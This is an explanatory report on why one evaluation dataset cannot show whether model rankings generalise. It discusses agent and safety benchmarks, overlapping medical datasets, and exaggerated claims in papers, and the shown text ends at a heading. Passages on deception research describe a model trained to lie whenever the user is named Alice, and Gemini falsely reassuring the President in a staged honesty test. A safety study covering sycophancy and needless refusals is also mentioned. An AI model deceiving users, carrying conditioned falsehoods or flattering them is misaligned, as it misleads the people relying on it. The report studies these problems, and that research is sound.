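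Now average each model's results over $D$ datasets of equal size with $N$ items in total. The quality $q_m$ is the same in every result, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The interaction takes a new value for each dataset, so the variance of its average is $\sigma_g^2/D$. The noise takes a new value for each item, so the variance of its average is $\sigma_e^2/N$. Reliability is the share of the variance between the models' averages that comes from lasting quality:

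$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_g^2/D + \sigma_e^2/N}$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' average scores and their lasting quality.

In an invented example, the variances of quality, interaction and item noise are 1, 1 and 50. These proportions are plausible, since they would fit models with about 85% accuracy whose lasting quality and interaction each have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how often two randomly chosen models would be ranked correctly if all three parts followed normal distributions.

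| Test | Total items | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset of 100 items | 100 | 0.40 | 72% |
| One dataset of 10,000 items | 10,000 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Two datasets of 50 items | 100 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Five datasets of 20 items | 100 | 0.59 | 78% |
| Five datasets of 2,000 items | 10,000 | 0.83 | 86% |

A hundred times as many items from one dataset raise reliability only from 0.40 to 0.50, and splitting the original 100 items between two datasets achieves the same. Extra items shrink $\sigma_e^2/N$ towards zero but leave $\sigma_g^2/D$ alone, because all the items in a dataset share the same interaction. With one dataset and unlimited items, the formula becomes

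$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

which is 0.50 in the example. No number of items can take a single dataset past this ceiling.

The same arithmetic applies to the lung classifier's 3-point lead over its rival. Even if the lead remained in a test on a million scans, which would rule out chance at the first hospital, the probability that the classifier has the higher lasting quality would be only 62% with the variances in the example.

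The ceiling also depends on how much the compared models differ in quality, and one dataset can be enough to separate models that are far apart. If the quality variance were 25 instead of 1, a single dataset of 100 items would have a reliability of 0.94, and a second dataset would add little. This helps explain why the ImageNet ranking held up so well across a decade of very different networks, while rankings of closely matched models did not.

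### Why one dataset can't reveal its own ceiling

A team with one dataset cannot tell how low its ceiling is, because it observes only the sum of quality and interaction. A 3-point lead could be 3 points of quality and no interaction, or 5 points of quality and an interaction of −2. Both would produce the same data, however many items the test has.

With two datasets, we can estimate $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$ separately, but only if some models were tested on both. Two results for the same model on one dataset share both $q_m$ and $g_{md}$, so their covariance across models is $\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_g^2$. Results for the same model on different datasets share only $q_m$, so their covariance is $\sigma_q^2$. The difference between the two covariances is the interaction variance, $\sigma_g^2$.

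The usual check on a single test, whether two random halves of its items rank the models alike, is misleading here because both halves contain the same interaction. In the invented example, the reliability calculated from such halves would be 0.998 for the 10,000-item dataset, but the dataset's reliability for ranking lasting quality is 0.50.

### Twenty-two benchmarks for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. The software around the model, known as a scaffold, gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalisability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Most of their results come from nine of these, for which a public leaderboard supplied almost 30,000 attempts at tasks by 54 models with 13 scaffolds. (They counted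 each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model.)

Rankings of complete systems, each consisting of a model and its scaffold, had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks. Rankings of the models alone, based on the same data, had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84. If a model does well because it suits a particular scaffold, a customer buying the two together should count that in its favour, but a researcher comparing models has to treat it as error. Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and on several their reliability was close to zero.

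Hardy and colleagues then calculated how reliable each ranking of models would be if the benchmark had unlimited tasks of the same kind.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability now | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
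| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The largest gain is 0.097, for τ-bench Airline, which tests customer service. USACO (competitive programming) and Online-Mind2Web (using websites) already have the most tasks and would gain almost nothing.

Scaffolds set these particular ceilings. Within one benchmark, reliability with unlimited tasks is

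$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the interaction between model and scaffold, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. A team can raise this ceiling without a new dataset by running its models with more scaffolds. How much that helps varies. On a scale where 1 means that two scaffolds rank the models identically, agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are rough, and the interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

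The calculation doesn't account for the limit of using only one benchmark. $\sigma_M^2$ includes any advantage that a model has only on that benchmark, so CORE-Bench Hard's ceiling of 0.892 is not evidence that its ranking would hold on another.

To estimate that second limit, Hardy and colleagues analysed the nine benchmarks jointly, which they could do because nine of the models had taken all of them. With $n_b$ benchmarks and unlimited tasks, reliability becomes

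$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \big(\sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_{BMA}^2/n_b\big)/n_a + \sigma_{BM}^2/n_b}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ covers only the differences that last across benchmarks, $\sigma_{BM}^2$ is the interaction between model and benchmark, and $\sigma_{BMA}^2$ is the part that depends on the combination of model, benchmark and scaffold. Putting the study's average estimates into this formula gives these approximate ceilings:

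| | One benchmark | Nine benchmarks | Unlimited benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaffold | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited scaffolds | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A team that uses only one scaffold cannot get above 0.82 by adding benchmarks. The limit is lower, at 0.69, for a team that adds scaffolds but uses only one benchmark. These limits are also uncertain, because the standard deviation $\sigma_{BM}$ is estimated at 0.52 with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.80.

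Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. By their figures, 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while running every task costs more than $47,000. They report a similar pattern for 13 other benchmarks from a collection called the Harbor Index.

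The rise to 0.75 is a prediction from a fitted statistical model, not a measured improvement, but simpler evidence supports the idea behind it. The study also ranks the models by average accuracy on each of the nine benchmarks and compares the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. Kendall's tau ranges from −0.40 to 0.59 and averages 0.22 over the 36 pairs, so a ranking from one of these benchmarks is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

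### Four benchmarks for safety

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six language models on social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered both directly and through three scaffolds. The reliability of a model's average over these conditions was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance.

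The study scored 60,112 answers, so a shortage of items can't explain either the low estimate or the wide interval. The reliability analysis had only four benchmarks and five models, because a sixth model lacked valid results for sycophancy. The estimate also varied with the choice of data, from 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark to 0.37 with the sixth model restored and 0.00 on the data before Gringras excluded any results. He concludes that nobody should decide whether to release a model on the basis of one composite safety score. That follows from the wide interval, which is equally compatible with a useless composite and a very good one.

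Gringras projects a reliability of 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Nearly all of the improvement would come from increasing the number of benchmarks from four to 12. If having too few benchmarks were the only source of error, that increase alone would raise reliability to 0.50.

Neither study quite matches the lung team's problem, because the studies' benchmarks test different abilities. A model can be good at customer service and bad at competitive programming without either dataset being unusual, and the analysis counts that difference as interaction. Datasets for a single task should agree better. In Pollet and McDermott's comparison of 12 algorithms on hospital records, the average tau between two datasets for the same medical question was 0.60, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 if scores are normally distributed. The correlation between models'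 scores on two similar datasets estimates the reliability of one dataset, so a single dataset may be a fairly good guide when the task is the same. However, three of the 12 algorithms were consistently weak, which makes agreement between datasets more likely.

### How many datasets are enough?

If every dataset has plenty of items, the noise term disappears and the formula gives the number of datasets needed for a target reliability $R$:

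$$D = \frac{R}{1-R} \cdot \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_q^2}$$

In the invented example, where the two variances are equal, reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes four datasets and reaching 0.90 takes nine. With the variance ratio implied by Gringras's central estimate, reaching 0.80 would take nearly 50 benchmarks. The ratio differs so much that no single number of datasets can suit every field.

The largest direct test comes from *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables that contain both text and numbers, for evaluating methods that predict one column from the others. *STRABLE* evaluated 445 combinations of text encoder and learning algorithm, then repeatedly split the tables into two separate sets and compared how the methods ranked on each. With 54 tables in each set, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.86, so about 7% of method pairs changed order.

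Each of those rankings has its own sampling error. An ideal ranking over all possible tables of this kind would have none, so a ranking from 54 tables should agree more closely with the ideal than with a ranking from another 54 tables. *STRABLE* estimates the agreement with the ideal as follows.

| Tables | Tau with the ideal ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.86 | 6.9% |
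| 54 | 0.90 | 4.9% |
| 108 | 0.93 | 3.5% |

Halving the share of wrongly ordered pairs takes about four times as many tables. Most of the agreement is already there with 27.

A few well-chosen datasets can sometimes reproduce the ranking of methods from a large collection. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) used measurable features of 112 time-series datasets to select a small subset, without looking at how the competing methods had performed. The best strategy chose five datasets whose ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 112. Repeatedly adding the dataset most unlike those already chosen also beat random selection. On 30 recommender-system datasets, careful selection was barely better than random.

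This result is about saving computing time. It requires a large collection of datasets to choose from, and Gusev and Zaytsev measured agreement with that collection, not with datasets outside it. The result does not show that any five datasets a field happens to have would be enough.

### Datasets are not random draws

The formula treats datasets as independent random draws from a population, and *STRABLE* explicitly makes the same assumption. But researchers publish the data they happen to have, often from the same few websites or hospitals. Two datasets from the same source may favour the same models for the same reason, one unrelated to model quality.

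The formula can allow for this. If the interactions on any two datasets have a correlation of $r$, the term $\sigma_g^2/D$ becomes

$$\sigma_g^2 \cdot \frac{1 + (D-1)\,r}{D}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the five datasets of 20 items in the invented example have a reliability of 0.48 instead of 0.59. Even with unlimited datasets and items, reliability would reach only 0.67, because all the datasets share part of the interaction, and that part never averages out. The tables in *STRABLE* come from 33 sources, so a random split will often put tables from the same source on both sides. The rankings from the two sides may then agree with each other better than either would with a ranking from entirely new sources.

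Datasets also differ in how informative they are. When Hardy and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, removing CORE-Bench Hard increased the uncertainty most, because it separates the models best. They warn against padding a collection with noisy tasks or near-duplicate benchmarks. A reliable ranking can also be invalid, because datasets that share a flaw can all rank the models in the same wrong order.

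Any estimate of reliability applies to a particular population, which somebody has to specify. The overall ranking in *STRABLE* held up in most of its eight fields of application but not in food, where tau with the full ranking was 0.27, lower than six randomly chosen tables would normally give. Text length mattered even more. Tau was only 0.09 between the ranking on the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell and the ranking on the third with the most. Most of the tables contain short entries such as names and categories, and the 0.93 figure applies to tables like those. Someone with a column of long product reviews would be applying the ranking to a different population.

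These objections weaken the case for counting datasets, but they don't strengthen the case for using only one. The limit on what one dataset can show doesn't depend on random sampling. It exists whenever some models have an advantage on that dataset that they lose elsewhere, because more items from the same source will repeat that advantage.

### When a larger test set is the right purchase

If the hospital that supplied the scans only wants to choose a classifier for its own patients, the interaction is part of what it wants to measure. It moves to the top of the formula:

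$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_g^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2/N}$$

In the invented example, this reliability is 0.80 with 100 items and 0.998 with 10,000. The hospital should therefore add more of its own scans rather than scans from elsewhere. Complete agent systems have very high figures for much the same reason, because the condition that might have caused error is part of what the customer is buying.

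Even this narrower purpose can require a great many items when models are closely matched. *PubTables-v2* (2025), which introduces a dataset for testing programs that extract tables from documents, drew 1,000 random subsets of various sizes from its 7,680 single-page test examples and compared each subset's ranking of models with the ranking on the full set. With 63 pages, about 90% of all pairs of models were in the same order as on the full set, but only 67% of pairs next to each other in the ranking were, and fewer than 1% of the subsets reproduced the whole ranking. With 4,000 pages, 33% of the subsets reproduced it, and even that figure is inflated because each subset contains more than half of the full set.

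*Touchstone Benchmark* (2024) reports a similar pattern for programs that outline organs in medical scans. Their rankings varied less on 743 cases from one dataset than on the 59 cases in that dataset's official test set, and varied least on a private dataset of 5,160 cases. The best and worst programs kept their places fairly well, while those in the middle moved more.

More items also help support a claim about other sources if the test set is very small. In the invented example, going from 10 items to 100 raises reliability from 0.14 to 0.40. Going to 1,000 items raises it to 0.49, and going to 10,000 raises it to 0.50. Item noise is as large as the interaction at 50 items and hardly matters beyond a few hundred.

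Cost can shift the balance, because a new dataset needs agreements, equipment and labelling rules before it yields its first item. Suppose setting up a dataset costs $c_d$ and each labelled item costs $c_i$. For a fixed budget, the most reliable design has

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c_d}{c_i} \cdot \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_g^2}}$$

items in each dataset. If setting up a dataset costs as much as labelling 1,000 items, the best size in the invented example is about 224 items. A team that already has 10,000 scans from one hospital would then do better to spend its next money on a second hospital. The lung team can't do this calculation from its own data, because $\sigma_g^2$ is the quantity that one dataset cannot reveal. It would have to borrow an estimate from a similar task where several datasets exist.

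## Why do specialised tasks have so few datasets?

Borrowing an estimate of the interaction requires a similar task with at least two independent datasets, and such a task can be hard to find. In some fields, nobody has published a second dataset. In others, several datasets exist, but they share patients, texts or annotators, so tests on them are not independent, or they measure different things under the same name. A catalogue of datasets would show that a second one is missing, but not that two entries contain the same scans or define the task differently.

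### No second dataset

In code review, developers check a colleague's change to a program before accepting it. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang et al., 2026) examined 104 papers on automating this work and divided it into 18 tasks. One of these is refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. The survey found one dataset for refactoring, and none in the papers that used large language models. Those papers also had no dataset for splitting up a change that mixes unrelated edits, or for predicting which other parts of the software a change will affect. Companies may have private datasets for these tasks, but the survey covers only published work.

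### Datasets that share patients

Medical scans look plentiful by comparison. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and searched them for duplicates. They shrank each scan to a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and recorded whether each of the 4,096 cells was brighter than the scan's median. They counted two scans as duplicates if at most 100 of these values differed. They found further overlaps by adjusting the method for particular datasets and tracing some overlaps by hand.

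When the 782 datasets from one repository are counted as one, 253 datasets remain, and 136 of them share scans with at least one other. Of these, 107 form a single cluster, linked by shared scans either directly or through other datasets. Two well-known liver datasets, LiTS and MSD03, contain some of the same scans under different names, so training on one and testing on the other would not be a true external test.

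Removing the duplicates shrinks the whole collection by only 7.2%, so the overlap affects the datasets' independence much more than the amount of data. A team can delete shared scans before testing if it knows about them, but many are hard to detect. Kirchhoff and colleagues inspected 4,000 pairs of similar scans that their method had not flagged and found that 974 were duplicates. Many of these were different reconstructions of the same scan.

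The best-known datasets of gallbladder removal videos overlap too. Cholec80 has 80 operations and CholecT50 has 50, but *SurgStreamer* (2026) counts only 85 different operations across the two. *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* (2025) reports that five videos from a third dataset, M2CAI16-Workflow, overlap with Cholec80's test set. A fourth, Cholec80-CVS, adds new labels to the Cholec80 videos. New labels allow researchers to study a new task, but they add no new patients, cameras or surgeons. According to *Efficient Frame Extraction* (2025), 13 surgeons performed all the operations in Cholec80.

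### One name for different things

Researchers use the word "deception" for several kinds of behaviour by language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make somebody believe something false to achieve an outcome. The paper contrasts this with conditioned responses, such as those of a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. That model was probably not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Other test sets contain models playing a deceptive character, and some researchers look for any statement that the model believes to be false. This variety may partly explain the uneven results of the deception detector described earlier.

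Definitions can differ even for something as concrete as whether an instrument is present in a video. Cholec80 and CholecT50 share most of their operations but label instrument presence under different protocols, so *SurgStreamer* never mixes their labels within a question.

### Why datasets are hard to make

Labelling data for specialised tasks takes a lot of specialists' time. If a radiologist took three minutes per scan, labelling the 2,000 scans in the lung example would take 100 hours, or 200 with a second reader to catch mistakes. Surgical videos are even harder to label. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports common problems collected from 92 experts over three years. A single video can last for hours, and even at one frame per second, each hour has 3,600 frames to label. Trained annotators also often disagree, for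 example about when one phase of an operation ends and the next begins.

For some tasks, the number of labels grows much faster than the amount of data. Software developers write requirements, which are statements of what a program should do, and may want to find pairs that conflict. A list of 100 requirements contains 4,950 pairs to label. *Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering* (Motger, Catot and Franch, 2025) found that datasets of pairs are mostly small or medium-sized, and links this to the cost of labelling.

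Rare events also make collection harder. Hospitals do not routinely record many kinds of operation, and dangerous complications seldom appear in the recordings they make. If a complication occurred in one operation in 200, a dataset of 80 operations would have a 67% chance of containing none. Collecting 50 cases would take about 10,000 operations.

Surgical data often include confidential patient information, and *Efficient Frame Extraction* gives this as a reason why few surgical datasets are public. Privacy concerns can also remove a dataset that researchers already use. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) lists eight datasets commonly used for face recognition. Two had already been retracted, including MS-Celeb-1M, which was retracted after a controversy over privacy.

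### Why other teams don't use the datasets that exist

Many teams never release the datasets they make. Motger and colleagues found 66 studies that applied language models to software requirements, but had to drop 21 because they could not get the paper or the data. Some teams were protecting intellectual property or an industrial partner's secrets, and some links were missing or broken.

The remaining 45 studies used 62 public datasets, of which 57% had no stated licence. Other teams can download these unlicensed datasets but may not know whether they can legally use them. The problem extends beyond software requirements. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of more than 1,800 text datasets, 69% of which had no specified licence on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

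Researchers also get little credit for building datasets, which others in machine learning often regard as mere engineering. Datasets are also poorly maintained, and errors can survive for decades. Longjohn and colleagues describe a 1994 dataset of German bank customers whose documentation mixes up or misdescribes the values of eight variables, such as listing people who lived rent-free as tenants. A researcher traced the original papers and donated a corrected version in 2019, but the faulty version has been widely used.

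Researchers keep using established datasets, partly for good reasons. They can compare new results with earlier ones, and teams without the resources to build a dataset can still compete. But Koch and colleagues also describe pressure to use a recognised benchmark, because a top result on one makes a paper more credible. Reviewers might be less impressed by results on a less familiar dataset, even if it suits the research question better.

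*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 popular datasets with 20 little-used ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own public ranking, while none of the little-used ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the others. The comparison is small, and it can't separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of the work's quality.

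### A few datasets for everyone, and many for one paper

Ott and colleagues studied records from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from machine learning papers, as did Koch and colleagues. Ott and colleagues, whose data run to 2022, found that the most-used 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as all the others combined. In computer vision, the same was true of the top 5%. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. The website captured roughly a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks were probably used more than its records show.

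Koch and colleagues measured concentration within 133 tasks by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If $n$ datasets have $x_1, \dots, x_n$ uses, with a mean of $\bar{x}$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when a task's papers use all its datasets equally and 1 when they use only one of them. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset appeared in seven papers and the other three appeared in one paper each. After adjusting for task size and age, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker for language tasks.

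Researchers often use datasets from other tasks, so building a dataset for a task evidently does not ensure that anyone will use it. In the median task, 57.8% of uses involved a dataset from another task, even though researchers had made most of the available datasets (a median of 62.5%) for that task. Only 7.5% of image generation papers used a dataset designed for image generation.

Borrowing was much more common in computer vision (a median of 72%) than in language (27%). Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to obtain and label, which would fit the cost explanation, but they leave the question open. They also found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

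Surgical AI, by contrast, has many datasets, but papers rarely use the same ones. Reinke and colleagues screened the surgical papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. The 46 papers used 38 different datasets, and 79% of the datasets appeared in only one of the papers, though papers at other conferences may also have used them.

The median test set had 22 videos, and the smallest had two. A success rate of 85% over 22 operations would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Treating every frame as a separate example hides this uncertainty. Resampling whole operations as well as frames made the confidence intervals about twice as wide for outlining instruments and, on one measure, 13 times as wide for recognising surgical actions. In 89 papers from the 2025 meeting, screened with a simpler protocol, datasets were about the same size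 as before, and validation had not generally improved.

Code review was even more fragmented. In Khan and colleagues' survey, the 60 papers without large language models used 60 different datasets. The 44 papers with them used 31, because 13 reused a dataset that the survey had already counted. Such reuse makes some results easier to compare. But several code review papers use overlapping datasets derived from the same body of examples, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it seems.

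### Many datasets, but no shared second one

A field can therefore have dozens of datasets and still lack a second one that several teams use for the same task. Suppose ten teams each test their own method on their own dataset. Testing every method on every dataset would give 100 results, but the teams have produced only ten. If one team tests method $A$ on dataset 1 and another tests method $B$ on dataset 2, the difference between their scores, leaving out item noise, is

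$$S_{A1} - S_{B2} = (q_A - q_B) + (h_1 - h_2) + (g_{A1} - g_{B2})$$

Here $q$ is lasting quality and $g$ is the interaction, as before, and $h$ is how easy a dataset is. The difference in ease does not cancel out. It would have if both teams had used dataset 1, but the interaction would have remained. Using a single dataset for all methods is therefore better for comparing them than using a different one for each, though neither makes it possible to separate quality from interaction. Testing the ten methods on the same two datasets would take only 20 results and allow a rough separation.

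Researchers usually do better than the ten teams in this example because they also run some rival methods on their own data, though they may tune those rivals less carefully. Two datasets are useful for comparing methods only if they cover the same task with compatible labels. Few pairs may meet this condition, even in a field with many datasets. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) catalogues more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets, but describes the two-dimensional ones as extremely fragmented.

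### Behaviour that researchers have to stage

Researchers who study deception by language models can generate as much text as they like, but they lack confidence about which examples are strategic deception. In 2025, Smith and colleagues argued that the field lacked the reliably labelled examples needed to test a detector. Deceptive behaviour had been hard to obtain without a special set-up because developers train models to act as honest assistants.

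A common solution is to put the model in a fictional scene. MASK, a set of tests for honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

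When four models were asked whether prompts like those in MASK were likely to occur in real use, three rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. This makes the labels doubtful, but it does not prove that the models regarded the scenes as fiction while answering, because the question itself may have made them more suspicious.

A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned. If the prompt really changed the model's belief, this false claim was not a lie.

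Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a stated intention to deceive makes the label much clearer. But a dataset labelled this way counts deception as honest when the model does not write down its intention, so it can't show whether a detector would catch those cases. Detectors that work on staged examples may well work on real ones, but testing that requires real examples. A second staged dataset would not be enough if the models in both were merely following a script.

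### What has changed since 2025

Much of the recent work makes existing datasets easier to find and check. Motger and colleagues have published a searchable catalogue of their 62 datasets. Kirchhoff and colleagues have put fingerprints of about 526,000 scans online, so a team can look for overlaps without sharing its images. They also propose a standard record of where a collection's scans came from. Licensing has not improved in the same way, at least for software requirements, where 15 of the 21 datasets released in 2025 had no explicit licence.

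Some new benchmarks reuse existing data. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) uses Cholec80, Cholec80-CVS and CholecT50 for different tasks, although most of the operations in these datasets are the same. *SurgStreamer* also uses HeiChole, a separate dataset of 33 gallbladder removals from three German centres. HeiChole gives a single label to two instruments that Cholec80 labels separately, so the researchers left out questions about them. They adapted and tuned part of their system on 24 of the operations, which left nine for testing.

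In code review, newer datasets cover more programming languages but rarely include some older tasks. Of the datasets in papers that use large language models, 32% are limited to one language, compared with 58% in other papers. Understanding a code change was a separate task in 16 of the 60 older datasets but in one of the 31 newer ones.

Researchers now have more chances to publish datasets and win recognition for them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for dataset papers in 2021. But even prize-winning datasets can see little use. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of research on educational data, found two with six uses each and another with only one. Koch and colleagues argued in 2021 that better incentives might not be enough, and called for significant funding to help people at less wealthy institutions build datasets.

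Large training collections may make independent test data scarcer. A collection from 2020 combined about 1,000 CT scans, while one from 2025 has about 300,000 MRI scans from 37 datasets. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn that as collections include more public datasets, fewer remain that do not overlap with the training data.

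## How does the shortage of datasets shape what researchers claim?

The lung team, which has scans from only one hospital, could limit its claim to that hospital. Reviews of published papers suggest that researchers with data from a single source often make broader claims anyway. The shortage of datasets only partly explains this, because researchers do the same in fields where a second dataset is available.

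### A dataset stands in for the task

When everyone working on a task uses the same dataset, they tend to report a higher score on it as progress on the task. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* gives ImageNet as an example. One of ImageNet's creators called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

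The other case is GLUE, a collection of English-language tests that its creators presented as a measure of general language understanding. They had informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. In 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

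Even results on more datasets would not support such a claim, according to the same paper, because "language understanding" has no definite boundary within which to sample. In the terms used earlier, both the conceptualisation inference and the extrapolation inference fail. The paper relies on two prominent examples, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 expert reviewers assessed the 445 that qualified. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability or quality that the benchmark was supposed to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a stated and widely accepted definition.

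Existing benchmarks supplied data for 42.6% of the new ones. A benchmark built this way may look like a second dataset for a task but not be independent of the first. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. The most direct check on extrapolation is to compare the benchmark with others for a similar ability, which 35.2% of the papers did.

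These percentages are approximate. When the team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages also cover only the people who build benchmarks, not those who later report scores on them.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied papers that report results for language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine and law. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each publication year. These abstracts generalise from a few models rather than from one dataset, but their claims also go beyond what was tested.

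### Studies without an external test

An external test could show whether a wider claim holds, but most studies don't run one. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covers 213 studies published since 2018. Only 40 (18.8%) had an external test, while 166 (77.9%) had only internal tests and seven did not report how they tested their models.

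The 18.8% figure overstates how many studies tested on independent data. Most of the 40 studies did no more than train on one public benchmark and test on another, for example the 2020 and then the 2021 edition of a brain tumour competition. Successive editions of one competition are unlikely to be independent sources. Few studies tested on patients from separate hospitals. The reviewers could not extract from any study how much performance fell with noisier images, lower resolution or a different source.

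A lack of data can't fully explain this. Brain tumour researchers can use several public collections, and many of the studies combined them to get a larger training set. Training on all of the collections leaves none for an external test.

Rates of external testing are similarly low in other medical fields. In the Parkinson's review discussed earlier, 20 of 264 studies (8%) had an external test. In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) found an external test in 14 (23%) of 62 studies that predicted outcomes such as survival, mostly in cancer patients.

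### The caveat is in the paper but not in the abstract

Dhiman and colleagues also recorded what each study recommended as the next step for its model, separately for the abstract and the main text.

| Recommended next step | Abstracts | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model in another setting or population | 4 (6.5%) | 21 (33.9%) |
| Use the model in clinical practice | 12 (19.4%) | 11 (17.7%) |
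| Other further research | 6 (9.7%) | 23 (37.1%) |
| Unclear or not stated | 40 (64.5%) | 7 (11.3%) |

Five times as many main texts as abstracts mention the need to test the model elsewhere, while recommendations to use the model are about equally common in both. Most abstracts named no next step. Their short length alone doesn't explain the difference, because a word limit would have removed recommendations for use as well. Of the 11 studies that recommended clinical use in the main text, six had no external test.

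The sample is small and covers eight months of 2019, and Dhiman and colleagues excluded studies of medical images. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger review, *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, which examined 152 studies of clinical prediction models from 2018 and 2019. Twenty-one abstracts recommended a model for daily practice, and 20 of those came from studies without an external test. The figure shows that these teams did not regard the missing test as a reason to withhold a recommendation, though not that they were less careful than others, since most studies of this kind have no external test.

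Medical researchers call misleading reporting of this kind "spin", whether or not it is intentional. *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction*, a plan for a review of intensive-care models, counts overestimating how well findings transfer to other settings as spin. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing a paper's claims with its evidence, attributes exaggeration partly to competition for readers' attention. Researchers would face that pressure even if datasets were plentiful, but a disappointing result on an external dataset would make a general claim harder to defend.

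Exaggerated claims can also mislead people outside research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in checking the accuracy of high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

### Years of tuning against one test set

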